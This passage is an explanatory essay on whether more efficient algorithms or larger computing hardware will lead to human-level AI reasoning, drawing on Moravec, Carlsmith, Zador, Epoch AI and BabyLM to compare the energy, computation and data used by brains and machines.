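# Efficient software or larger hardware: which leads to human-level reasoning?

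## What are the two sides disagreeing about?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) can make a system more capable by improving the software, so that the same machine does more, or by running much the same software on more hardware. Nearly every laboratory does both, but researchers disagree about which leads to human-level reasoning and which should come first. One side holds that the hard problem is to find a compact algorithm that reasons well with modest resources, and that researchers should solve it before they scale anything up. The other side expects general methods to reach the goal sooner if developers keep giving them more computation, and would work on efficiency later.

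The "hard problem" in this dispute is an engineering problem. Philosophers of mind use the same term for the question of why brain activity comes with conscious experience, but neither side's argument depends on the answer.

The argument has run for decades. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1978) complained that AI researchers were working on machines far too small for the job, which made some of their problems impossibly difficult. By his account, the field's founders had suspected this but hoped that clever mathematics and better computers would soon make up the difference. The stakes are larger now because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

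### The terms

An algorithm, such as the long division procedure taught in school, is a set of instructions for processing data to carry out a task. Most of today's leading AI systems use neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units loosely inspired by the brain's neurons. Each connection has an adjustable strength, and these strengths, along with some other numbers, are the network's parameters. During training, a program feeds the network a very large number of examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Inference is the use of the trained network, for example to compute a reply to a typed question. Engineers count computation in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers.

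Scale includes the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and the compute, measured in FLOP, used in training and inference. For most of the past decade, developers increased the compute used in training. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have recently made more of their gains by letting models compute for longer at inference, writing out intermediate steps before the answer. A model with few parameters can therefore still use a lot of compute if it needs many steps.

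Software efficiency means how little computation, memory, data or energy a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Using fewer resources is not evidence of efficiency if the method also performs worse. A method can also be efficient with one resource and not another. For example, a network may need little computation to run but have needed an enormous quantity of text to train. Sample efficiency is about data alone, and means how few examples or how little experience a learner needs to acquire a skill. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel offers it as one definition of intelligence and doubts that the industry has improved it much in recent years. He thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the data instead.

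Human-level reasoning here means working through unfamiliar problems in several steps, across a broad range of intellectual tasks, about as well as a capable adult. It is narrower than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a hypothetical system that matches or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. It also sets no limit on the resources a system may use. Some definitions of intelligence do consider resources. Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, cites the computer scientist Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and François Chollet, who defines it by the ability to acquire new skills. Bennett's own definition includes how fast a system adapts and how much energy it needs. Including efficiency in the definition settles part of the dispute before anyone examines a machine.

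### What software can buy, and what hardware can

A route-planning problem shows how far efficient software and larger hardware can replace each other. A traveller wants the shortest round trip from home that visits each of a number of cities once. Brute force means solving a problem by trying or storing very many possibilities, with little use of the problem's structure. Here, it generates every order of visiting, adds up the distances and keeps the shortest. With 15 cities besides home, there are 15 choices for the first stop, 14 for the second, and so on down to one, which gives 1,307,674,368,000 orderings, or about 1.3 trillion. The entry on *brute force* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, uses the same figure and calls the method "clearly very stupid" because it considers even absurd routes.

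In 1962, Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, proposed a better method, now usually called Held–Karp. Suppose the traveller has visited cities A, B and C in one of six possible orders and is now in D. The rest of the trip depends only on the current city and which cities remain, so the program can keep the shortest of the six routes and discard the others. Held–Karp does this for every group of cities, from the smallest groups to the largest, and stores the shortest distance for each combination of group and last city. The number of steps grows roughly as n² × 2ⁿ, where n is the number of cities. For 15 cities, that is 225 × 32,768, or about 7.4 million steps.

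The times in this table assume a computer that handles a billion orderings or a billion steps a second. This makes brute force look slightly faster than it would be, since each ordering takes several additions.

| Cities besides home | Orderings by brute force | Time | Steps by Held–Karp | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | under a microsecond | 800 | under a microsecond |
| 15 | 1.3 trillion | 22 minutes | 7.4 million | 7 milliseconds |
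| 20 | 2.4 billion billion | 77 years | 419 million | 0.4 seconds |

Doubling the computer's speed cuts the brute-force time for 20 cities from 77 years to about 39. Going from 15 cities to 16 multiplies the number of orderings by 16, so doubling the speed isn't enough to solve for even one more city in the same time. Solving for 20 cities in the 22 minutes that 15 took would require a computer about 1.9 million times faster, or nearly 21 doublings. With Held–Karp, each doubling allows close to one extra city in the same time.

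So better software can substitute for more hardware than anyone could buy. But Held–Karp needs far more memory than brute force. For n cities it must store about n × 2ⁿ distances, some 490,000 for 15 cities and 21 million for 20, while brute force stores little more than the map. Held–Karp saves no meaningful time on five cities, and at 1,000 cities neither method would finish on any computer that anyone could build. According to the Jargon File entry, when a problem is small, the extra machine time for brute force may cost less than the programmer's time for a cleverer program, which may also have more bugs.

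The example applies only partly to reasoning. A mathematician can state the tour problem in a sentence and prove how the work grows under each method. Nobody has a comparable formula for reasoning, so nobody can tell whether today's systems are closer to brute force or to Held–Karp.

### Moravec's trade-off

In a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) applied the same trade-off to minds. A programmer who wants to reproduce what a brain does must choose how coarsely to copy it. At the finest grain, the program simulates every neuron and its connections. This takes a huge amount of computation but rather little invention. Moravec thought that, given good models of neurons and a wiring diagram, the remaining work would be daunting only because of the instruments and computers it required. At a coarser grain, the program uses any calculation that does the job of a few hundred neurons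 at a time, such as detecting an edge in an image. Moravec's own estimate of the brain's computation assumes this grain. At the coarsest grain, the program carries out human-like thought in abstract terms and ignores the nervous system.

Each step towards abstraction widens the range of permissible programs. Some of the new candidates need much less computing power, but the good ones are harder to find because there are more programs to search through. Moravec allowed that a very abstract program might run on the ordinary computers of 2000, but that devising it might take lifetimes of work by geniuses. He also allowed that even the most efficient program might need many times the power of those machines, and that devising it might be beyond human ability.

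Moravec's argument is based on reasoning about search, not an experiment, and he had no unit for comparing ingenuity with calculations per second. He still seems right that more computing power can make up for less ingenuity, at least for a programmer working unaided. But his argument doesn't establish how much computing power replaces a given amount of ingenuity, and most of the disagreement between the two sides comes from different guesses about this.

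Moravec took a position between the two. He expected perception and control programs for robots to improve step by step as computers grew more powerful, with commercial trial and error taking over where insight failed. He expected abstract reasoning to come last.

### Four strategies

The efficiency-first strategy is to find an algorithm that reasons well on modest resources before scaling anything up. The company closest to this strategy is Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory that Ben Spector, Asher Spector and Aidan Smith founded. According to Cahn's *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, its premise is that scale alone is not enough, because developers have run out of internet text and current models use data wastefully. The founders want models that are 1,000 times more data-efficient, according to the notes to TechCrunch's *This Sequoia-backed lab thinks the brain is the floor, not the ceiling*.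 Cahn's firm is an investor, and the laboratory had no product when TechCrunch interviewed the founders, so these sources are evidence only of what the founders intend. The laboratory also fits the efficiency-first strategy only loosely, because it aims to use less data, and a learner that needs fewer examples might well need more computation for each.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds the scale-first view that developers should give general methods more computation and leave efficiency for later. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he still held a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, called "The Big Blob of Compute". According to this hypothesis, clever techniques and new methods matter little compared with a handful of factors. Those he listed on the podcast include raw computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and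 an objective that can scale. Amodei regards the hypothesis as basically the same as that of "The Bitter Lesson", a later essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. His list is less purely about hardware than its name suggests, because people must also choose the data and the objective well.

An unbounded-first researcher starts with a theoretical solution that assumes unlimited computation, then looks for practical approximations. The standard example is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the actions with the best expected results. No computer can run it, because no general procedure can find the shortest program that reproduces a given set of data. Bennett notes that working approximations exist, but disputes that AIXI marks the upper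 limit of intelligence. He objects that a program's length depends on the machine that interprets it, so "simplest" has no meaning until a machine is chosen. Hutter's approach, like Amodei's, postpones the question of efficiency, but it calls for a precise definition before any investment in hardware.

Andrej Karpathy, formerly a researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote in a July 2024 post, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, that models must "first get larger before they can get smaller". He argues that training models to predict internet text forces them to memorise many facts, because the text mixes those facts with examples of good thinking. Only a large model can help to rewrite the text into a cleaner form, from which a later model can learn before helping to improve the text again. The Decoder's *AI models might need to scale down to scale up again* quotes his bet on very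 small models that think "very well and reliably".

Developers already do part of this. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* describes two techniques. The first is to train a small model on more data than would minimise training costs, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. The second is distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot by itself raise the best performance. That supports Karpathy's order of events for distilled models, but it does not rule out that somebody could have found an equally good small model directly.

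Karpathy and the founders of Flapping Airplanes may therefore want much the same machine but disagree about how to build it. Cahn presents the choice as "research" against "scaling", but grants that the divide is far from absolute, since breakthroughs let laboratories do more with the same computation and research needs chips. In practice, he expects a laboratory that puts computation first to favour work that produces results in a year or two, and one that puts research first to back a range of uncertain projects over five or ten years.

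Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, fits none of the four neatly. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026. He predicted that a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming what AI can do. Someone could agree with him without being particularly interested in small computers, because the new method might need as much computing power as the old one.

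### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that AI researchers should "solve the hard problem first" usually means that efficient algorithms for human-level reasoning exist, that human-level reasoning requires them, and that researchers should look for them before doing anything else. These claims need different evidence, and the first can be true while the other two are false.

The 15-city tour is an example of this. A person with one tour to plan and 22 minutes to spare does not need the efficient algorithm, Held–Karp. If inventing it would take that person a month, looking for it first would be a mistake. At 20 cities the person does need it, because planning the tour without it takes 77 years. Whether efficiency is necessary thus depends on the size of the problem and the available hardware, so the answer can change as hardware improves.

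In *How hard is implementing intelligence?*, Ngo (2018) guessed that an efficient AGI could probably run on the hardware of the day, but that working out how to build one efficiently is significantly harder than working out how to build one at all. If so, the first AGI will use far more computing power than it strictly needs. As evidence, he noted that well-known successes, such as the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo, needed both new algorithms and state-of-the-art hardware. If cleverness alone were the bottleneck, he reasoned, researchers should sometimes invent methods that need much less computing power than they already have, and he found it difficult to think of cases. This is weak evidence, as Ngo half concedes. Computing power is so abundant that few people seriously try to make old methods run on very little of it, so examples would be rare even if it were possible.

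The second claim can also hold without the third. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel describes the leading laboratories' plan for jobs that require constant work on unfamiliar problems. They intend to automate AI research with systems that still learn inefficiently, then have those systems solve sample efficiency. A laboratory could follow this plan and still agree that human-like learning requires a more efficient algorithm. The plan fails if the remaining research requires the kind of learning that the systems lack, and Patel leaves open whether it does.

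The third claim also doesn't depend on the second. A researcher might look for an efficient algorithm first because it would cost less to run, or because a compact solution might explain more about reasoning, while accepting that a large enough machine would also reach human-level reasoning.

The claim that an efficient program exists has the most obvious support. Smith, of Flapping Airplanes, calls the brain an "existence proof" that other algorithms are possible, in remarks that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC carried on its website. Even if he is right and a program could match the brain's efficiency on a computer, that wouldn't show how long people would take to find it. On Moravec's account, the less computing power a program needs, the longer people should expect to search for it. To argue that efficient software will come first, an advocate must estimate the length of that search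 and compare it with the time and money that the less efficient route of using larger hardware would take.

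## How much more do machines use than brains?

The brain must use less than machines do to serve as proof that efficient software exists, and whether it does depends on what one counts. Good figures are available for large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. Training one can take tens of thousands of times more energy than a brain uses in 30 years, but the trained model may use less energy to answer a simple question than a person's brain would.

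### Power

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, the figure used in Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). Over 30 years, that is about 5,300 kilowatt-hours.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a large model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The estimate starts from 246 million hours of work by Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which draws up to 700 watts. Epoch roughly doubled that wattage to allow for the other equipment in the servers, added a fifth for cooling and power conversion, and assumed that the machines ran on average at three quarters of their peak draw. The number of chip-hours comes largely from xAI's public statements, which are often vague, so the total could be well off. If the estimate is right, the same electricity could power about 59,000 brains for 30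 years.

That covers only the final training run. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), final runs at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai took less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development, and most of the rest went to experiments and to models that the companies never released. Training runs are also using more power. Epoch AI expects the largest single runs in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, the same power as 200 million to 800 million brains.

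But a developer needs to train a model only once. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, pointed out that animals learn individually, while a robot's learning can be copied to other machines. He expected large computers at the factory to do the training and copy the results into many robots with modest processors. Chatbots work in much the same way, except that the copies run in data centres. If a model that took as much energy to train as Grok 4 answered only a billion messages, each message's share of the training energy would be 310 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for more than 15 hours. Over a trillion messages, the share would fall to 0.31 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for about a minute.

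Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses around 0.6 watt-hours to reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A brain uses that much in 108 seconds, so a person who takes longer to write an equally good reply uses more energy than the chatbot, even counting only the brain. However, this comparison is for easy work. Free chatbots do little intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Ostrovsky notes that AI agents, which use a model to carry out longer tasks such as programming, need substantially more energy. Human-level reasoning would presumably be more like the work agents do.

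### Computation

Nobody can measure the brain's computing speed directly, so researchers usually estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to do the same work.

Moravec began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written robot-vision programs that do something similar. He treated the retina's job as detecting edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) instructions per second. In an earlier version of the estimate, recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³.

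Carlsmith objects that the retina does much more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully appear to need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the retina alone. He is very unsure of these figures, however, and thinks such networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

Carlsmith's preferred method starts from the brain's cells. Neurons communicate by sending electrical pulses across connections called synapses. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and on the estimates he finds most plausible, each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Synapses therefore receive a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ pulses per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each pulse, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thinks this range could also cover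 the processing that determines whether a neuron fires, and plausibly learning too, although learning is a major source of uncertainty. He expects the brain's other chemical and electrical signals to add comparatively little.

Carlsmith checked his main range against image recognition. The network EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture. A person can recognise ten pictures a second, which would take the network 10¹⁰ FLOP a second. If the task occupies 1 per cent of the visual cortex, and fully human accuracy would take 100 times more computation, the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. He calls these assumptions "very made-up", so the agreement with his main range is weak evidence.

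Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to do what the brain does, and puts the probability that more than 10²¹ is necessary below 10 per cent. He compares his estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough, though somebody might build a bridge with fewer. In the full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he adds that a real computer would need enough memory and fast enough access to it.

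The two estimates rest on different assumptions about software efficiency. Moravec's figure is for very efficient programs that imitate whole groups of neurons, while Carlsmith's range allows for modelling every cell's signalling. Anyone who cites Moravec's lower number as the hardware requirement for human-level AI is therefore assuming that programmers will find such efficient software.

At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds). Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times the brain's total. Its estimate for Grok 4 is about 5×10²⁶, or 500 times the brain's total. In September 2026 Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The leading models of 2026 have no comparable estimates, but some may well have used more, since Epoch finds that training computation for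 leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

The 500-fold gap does not measure how much computation models waste. A brain uses much of its computation for seeing and moving, so 10²⁴ overstates the computation a person needs to learn to reason. A model is trained on far more text than anyone could read, and stores correspondingly more facts. A fair test of software efficiency would compare the two at equal performance, but no one has trained a model to match one adult's abilities and nothing else.

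No similar gap appears when a model answers simple requests. A chatbot reply takes roughly 10¹⁴ calculations by Ostrovsky's estimate, and a brain could do that many in a tenth of a second by Carlsmith's central estimate of its speed.

### Data

Developers typically train large language models on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). A person who hears 20,000 words a day, a figure assumed here only for scale, hears about 146 million by the age of 20. One trillion words is nearly 7,000 times that.

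The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how well a model can learn from an amount of text closer to what a child encounters. Entrants may use up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. The latest published results are in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). Many teams tried to imitate schooling by putting easier material first, but the best results came from changes to the network's design or its training objective. One winner was a diffusion model, which learns by restoring text corrupted during training. Extra computation did not reliably produce a better model, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who thinks better learning methods remain to be found.

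A common test gives a model two sentences that differ in one point of grammar and checks whether it assigns the correct one a higher probability. Bazin and colleagues compared several such studies and found that models trained on realistic amounts and kinds of language generally did not reach human performance. Making the training text more like what children hear had mixed effects.

Mastering grammar also falls far short of reasoning. Large models can often pick up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. When the organisers considered testing the competition's models this way, Charpentier and colleagues reached a more telling conclusion: the ability does not emerge robustly from so little data. They cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism for it developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), at least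 25 times the competition's larger word limit.

Even the child-sized limit gives models an advantage over children. The third round's rules let a model go through its 100 million words ten times, and more passes had improved performance in the previous round. The organisers had originally defended repetition by arguing that people can revisit their memories. Bazin and colleagues reply that this is a strong assumption about how children learn grammar, and that no one has justified it. They also found that only about 19 per cent of the training text for the second round's winning model was transcribed speech. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the call for the fourth round, keeps both word limits and adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

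Children also see, touch and move, so a full count of a person's data should include more than words. On Moravec's figures, each eye processes ten million points of image a second, or about 4×10¹⁵ points over 20 years of 16-hour days. That is far more than the number of letters in ten trillion words. But most of those points repeat what the eye saw a moment earlier, and people who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason without them. The amount of visual data therefore does little to explain how people learn language from so few words.

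Adding pictures has not helped much in BabyLM either. In 2024 no entry beat the organisers' own baseline models for combined text and images, and Charpentier and colleagues report that such models remain difficult to train. But captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's experience. Bazin and colleagues note that a parent talking to a child often points, gestures or looks at the same object. *The BabyVLM Workshop* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes plans for a separate competition on learning language together with vision.

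Inherited structure is better treated as software than as data. A newborn's brain is already organised in ways that help it learn, and a programmer who built equally useful structure into a network would call it part of the design. Evolution had to discover this structure, and the genome can hold only a few billion bits, but calling the structure data would hide what an efficiency-first researcher hopes to find.

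### Is the brain close to a physical limit?

The writer Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is already near the practical physical limits of energy efficiency. His main reason is that moving information takes energy, and moving it farther takes more. A synapse both stores the strength of a connection and does the calculation that uses it, so the information hardly moves. An ordinary AI chip must keep fetching connection strengths from memory. Cannell estimates that about 1,000 chips, using a megawatt in total, could run 1,000 separate copies of a brain-sized network. That is a kilowatt per copy, 50 times the brain's 20 watts.

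Some critics say that Cannell's formula overstates the energy needed to send a signal down a wire, and point to network cables that seem to use much less. Cannell defends the formula because it predicts roughly the right capacitance for real wires. Carlsmith's work gives another reason for caution. He calculates that an idealised computer on 20 watts could perform at most about 7×10²¹ FLOP per second, or about 10¹⁹ with present designs for multiplier circuits. Both are far above 10¹⁵. That doesn't refute Cannell, because the idealised computer uses no energy to move information and the brain may not perform anything like a FLOP, but it shows that the limit depends heavily on which uses of energy one counts.

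Another objection, more relevant to software, is that thinking might not require as many operations as the brain performs, even if the brain performs them with as little energy as physics allows. Neurons are slow, so a brain couldn't use a method that needs a thousand sequential steps for each image, however few operations it took overall, but a computer could. Cannell doubts that conventional computers could do everything the brain does on a small fraction of its energy, but the argument about wires and synapses cannot show which algorithms exist.

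Critics also question whether energy matters much. An airliner uses far more energy than a bird, but it crosses an ocean faster. At the electricity prices that Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4, running one of Cannell's kilowatt copies for a year would cost between about $700 and $1,750. The chips would cost more, but the power bill would not stop anyone from using a machine that could do a skilled person's job. Cannell himself thinks that limited knowledge of the brain's algorithms is holding AI back, so someone can accept his view of the hardware and still favour looking for better software.

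### Hardware's share and software's share

Training Grok 4 used more energy than a brain uses in 30 years because it took more operations and each operation used more energy. Better software can reduce the number of operations, while the energy per operation depends mostly on the hardware. The overall ratio of about 59,000 comes from Epoch's energy figure and the brain's 20 watts, so Carlsmith's estimate affects only how much of it is due to each factor.

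| Assumed speed of the brain (FLOP per second) | Operations: Grok 4's training compared with 30 years of a brain | Energy per operation: Grok 4's training compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 50,000 times as many | about the same |
| 10¹⁵ | 500 times as many | 110 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 times as many | 11,000 times as much |

Carlsmith's range is too wide to settle whether software or hardware explains most of the gap. Software could account for nearly all of it at the low end, while hardware accounts for nearly all of it at the high end. At his central figure, software accounts for the larger share.

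The data gap is easier to attribute, because better chips don't change how many words a given learning method needs. This gap is due to software, including whatever structure the learner starts with. More computing power could still help close it indirectly, by making it practical to use a method that does more computation on each word. The brain may already learn this way. If Grok 4's developers used ten trillion words, its training took about 5×10¹³ FLOP per word. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 20 years performs nearly 100 times as many FLOP for each word it hears, although much of that computation has nothing to do with language.

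Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, a 110-fold difference in energy per operation would disappear in about 14 years, but the model would still need as many operations and as much text.

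## Did evolution's limits give the brain efficient software?

A person learns to talk and reason from far less text than a language model needs, and probably with fewer operations than the largest training runs use. One explanation has three premises: brains evolved under tight limits on the resources the body could supply, natural selection under such limits favours efficient designs, and some of the brain's efficiency lies in its algorithms. The argument supports looking for better AI software only if all three are true. If the brain's efficiency came only from its cells and wiring, it would be a reason to build better chips, and programmers could learn little from it.

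### Energy, space and time

The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, or around 20 watts. Much of that energy is used to send pulses between neurons and respond to them. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003), the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated that pulses use so much energy that perhaps fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can be highly active at once. A brain therefore can't use a method that needs most of its neurons to fire rapidly at the same time.

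Skull size limits the brain less than it seems to. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, but a newborn's brain is only about a third of its adult size. Anthropologists also disagree about whether the pelvis or the mother's energy supply does more to determine when birth happens.

A brain that has to respond quickly does better if neurons that work together are close together, because signals take time to travel between them. Thin nerve fibres without fatty insulation carry pulses at roughly a metre per second, so a pulse would take about 150 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Thicker or insulated fibres are many times faster, but they take up room and push other neurons further apart.

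Animals also have little time to learn. A colt can walk within hours of birth, a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months, and a spider can hunt from the start (Zador 2019, *A critique of pure learning*). People take much longer, but even a whole lifetime gives them less than a million hours of experience (Griffiths 2020, *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*).

These limits are real, but they can change. Brain size roughly tripled in the human lineage over the past few million years, so the benefits of a larger brain must have outweighed the need for more food and the harder births.

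### A genome too small for the wiring diagram

Zador's main argument is that the genome parents pass on is too small to specify each of the brain's connections. The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. Each is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, for a total of less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 synapses each, or at least 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing where every connection goes would take 3.7×10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold (Zador puts it at a million times or more), even if the genome did nothing else.

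The genome of *C. elegans*, a small worm, has ample room to specify each of its 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. The human genome is too small to specify a brain this way, so it must instead contain rules for growing one, such as a rule that connects each neuron to its nearest neighbours, or one that repeats the same small circuit many times. Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck". He suggests that it favours general-purpose wiring, and cites the similarity between the parts of the cortex that handle sight and sound.

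Zador also concedes that genome size is not fixed. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as a human's. He infers that the small human genome might be an advantage, because an organism that inherits only general rules can't inherit every accident of its ancestors' lives. The lungfish doesn't prove this, because much of the DNA in very large genomes is repetitive and a large genome need not carry many more instructions. But even 40 human genomes would hold far less information than a full wiring diagram of the brain.

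Zador thinks animals learn quickly mainly because they inherit highly structured brains, and that most animal behaviour does not come from clever learning. If so, the brain is less likely to contain one brilliant learning algorithm. The inherited structure still counts as software, but evolution used vast resources to find it, testing many quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years.

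### How limits might shape reasoning

Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, connects limits to thought more directly, tracing three features of human intelligence to three limits. People have little time to learn, so they need strong inductive biases, which are anything other than the data that leads a learner to favor one conclusion over another. Each person has a single brain of fixed power, so people must break problems into parts and reuse old solutions. And because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another, people depend on language, teaching and institutions that outlast them.

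His example of limited computation is the Rubik's cube. Computers have shown that 20 moves are always enough to solve it, but the shortest solutions have little pattern. The fastest people use about 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and aim for intermediate goals, such as finishing one side. Their method fits in a short booklet, and it takes more moves than necessary but far less searching and memory.

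These methods are efficient software by any definition, but people invented them within a few decades and taught them to each other. At most, evolution supplied a brain that could invent and learn them. Griffiths also reasons from the problems people face to the methods that would suit those problems. That can explain why an efficient method would be useful to a creature with one small brain, but showing that selection produced such a method requires other evidence.

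### Does selection economise?

Part of that evidence is in the brain's wiring. According to *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), most connections in biological networks are short, with a small but important set of long ones. Together, they use more resources than the minimum that rewiring could achieve, but much less than the maximum. Selection apparently kept some resource-intensive connections because they were useful. MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023) suggests that this trade-off between resource use and performance may help explain why the brains of many species have similar layouts.

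Zador gives a simple reason why evolution might favour animals that have less to learn after birth. Suppose one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. If both reach the same adult level, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and it can breed sooner. In a fast-changing environment, though, the slower learner may end up better adapted, which would make the extra month worthwhile. Humans, with their long childhoods, are an extreme case of slow learning.

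The best evidence that selection favours efficient software comes from the senses. Horace Barlow, a British neuroscientist, proposed in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformation of Sensory Messages* (1961) that the early stages of perception remove redundancy, the part of a message that the receiver could have predicted. In a view of a clear sky, nearly every point matches its neighbours, so an eye that signals mainly the edges can send far fewer pulses. Neuroscientists call this efficient coding. Simon Laughlin found an example in the blowfly in 1981. He compared the responses of certain cells in the fly's eye with the contrasts in natural scenes, and showed that the cells used each level of output about equally often, which lets a cell with a limited range of outputs carry the most information.

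*Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* explains that a system has to predict what comes next in a sequence to encode it with as few signals as possible. But a code that suits one environment is wasteful in another, so it has to adapt as conditions change. The code can develop over generations or within one lifetime, so finding an efficient code in an adult animal doesn't show whether evolution supplied the code itself or a way of learning it.

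Efficient coding is an algorithm, because a computer could use the same code. But in *Redundancy Reduction Revisited* (2001), Barlow wrote that he had overemphasised compression and economy in the number of neurons, although he still considered redundancy important. The visual cortex has far more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres, which would be surprising if the brain mainly worked to describe the world as briefly as possible. The evidence for economical coding is thus strongest in the early stages of sight and hearing, which are far removed from reasoning.

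### Networks that pay for long connections

Researchers can't rerun evolution without its limits, but they can impose a limit on an artificial network and see what changes. In 2023, Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues limited a network's wiring. Gates Cambridge's *AI system self-organises to resemble brains of complex organisms* (2023) describes how they gave each unit a location in a virtual space and made two units harder to connect the further apart they were. The network then learned a simplified version of a maze task that researchers give to rats and macaques.

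Like real brains, the networks developed hubs, which are highly connected units that pass information between others, and individual units that responded to several things, such as different locations in the maze, instead of each specialising in one.

Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, repeated the approach with several of the same researchers and gave more detail. Each network had 100 units, spaced evenly in a box of 5 × 5 × 4. It saw a goal in one corner of a small grid for 20 time steps, had to remember it for 10 more, and then had 20 steps to consider two options before choosing the one closer to the goal. Training minimised this total:

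task error + γ × Σ |W × D × C|

Here, W is the strength of a connection, D is the distance between the two units, and C measures how easily signals can travel between them by all routes. γ sets how strong the penalty is. The researchers trained 1,000 of these networks, and another 1,000 that were penalized only for the strength of their connections.

The networks penalised for long connections divided into more distinct modules and concentrated their strength in fewer connections. The same happened when Sheeran and colleagues trained 100 networks of each kind on a different task, recognising spoken digits, using units that send pulses as neurons do. The pattern therefore seems to come from the penalty rather than the task.

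Hubs and modules are structure because they describe where the connections run. Units with mixed responses are closer to software, since a network with no physical layout could use the same code. But the networks that ignored distance also learned the task, so the limit was not necessary for solving it. The task, picking the nearer of two squares, also requires little reasoning. However, a later paper, *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, reports that networks with the brain's real geometry had a learning advantage on a cognitive task. It also reports that only networks with a spatial layout could predict activity in human brain scans.

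### Networks that pay for activity

Energy limits might affect algorithms more directly. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain cancels the signals it expects and concentrates on surprises. Earlier researchers had usually built this arrangement into their models. Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, tested whether it would appear by itself under energy limits.

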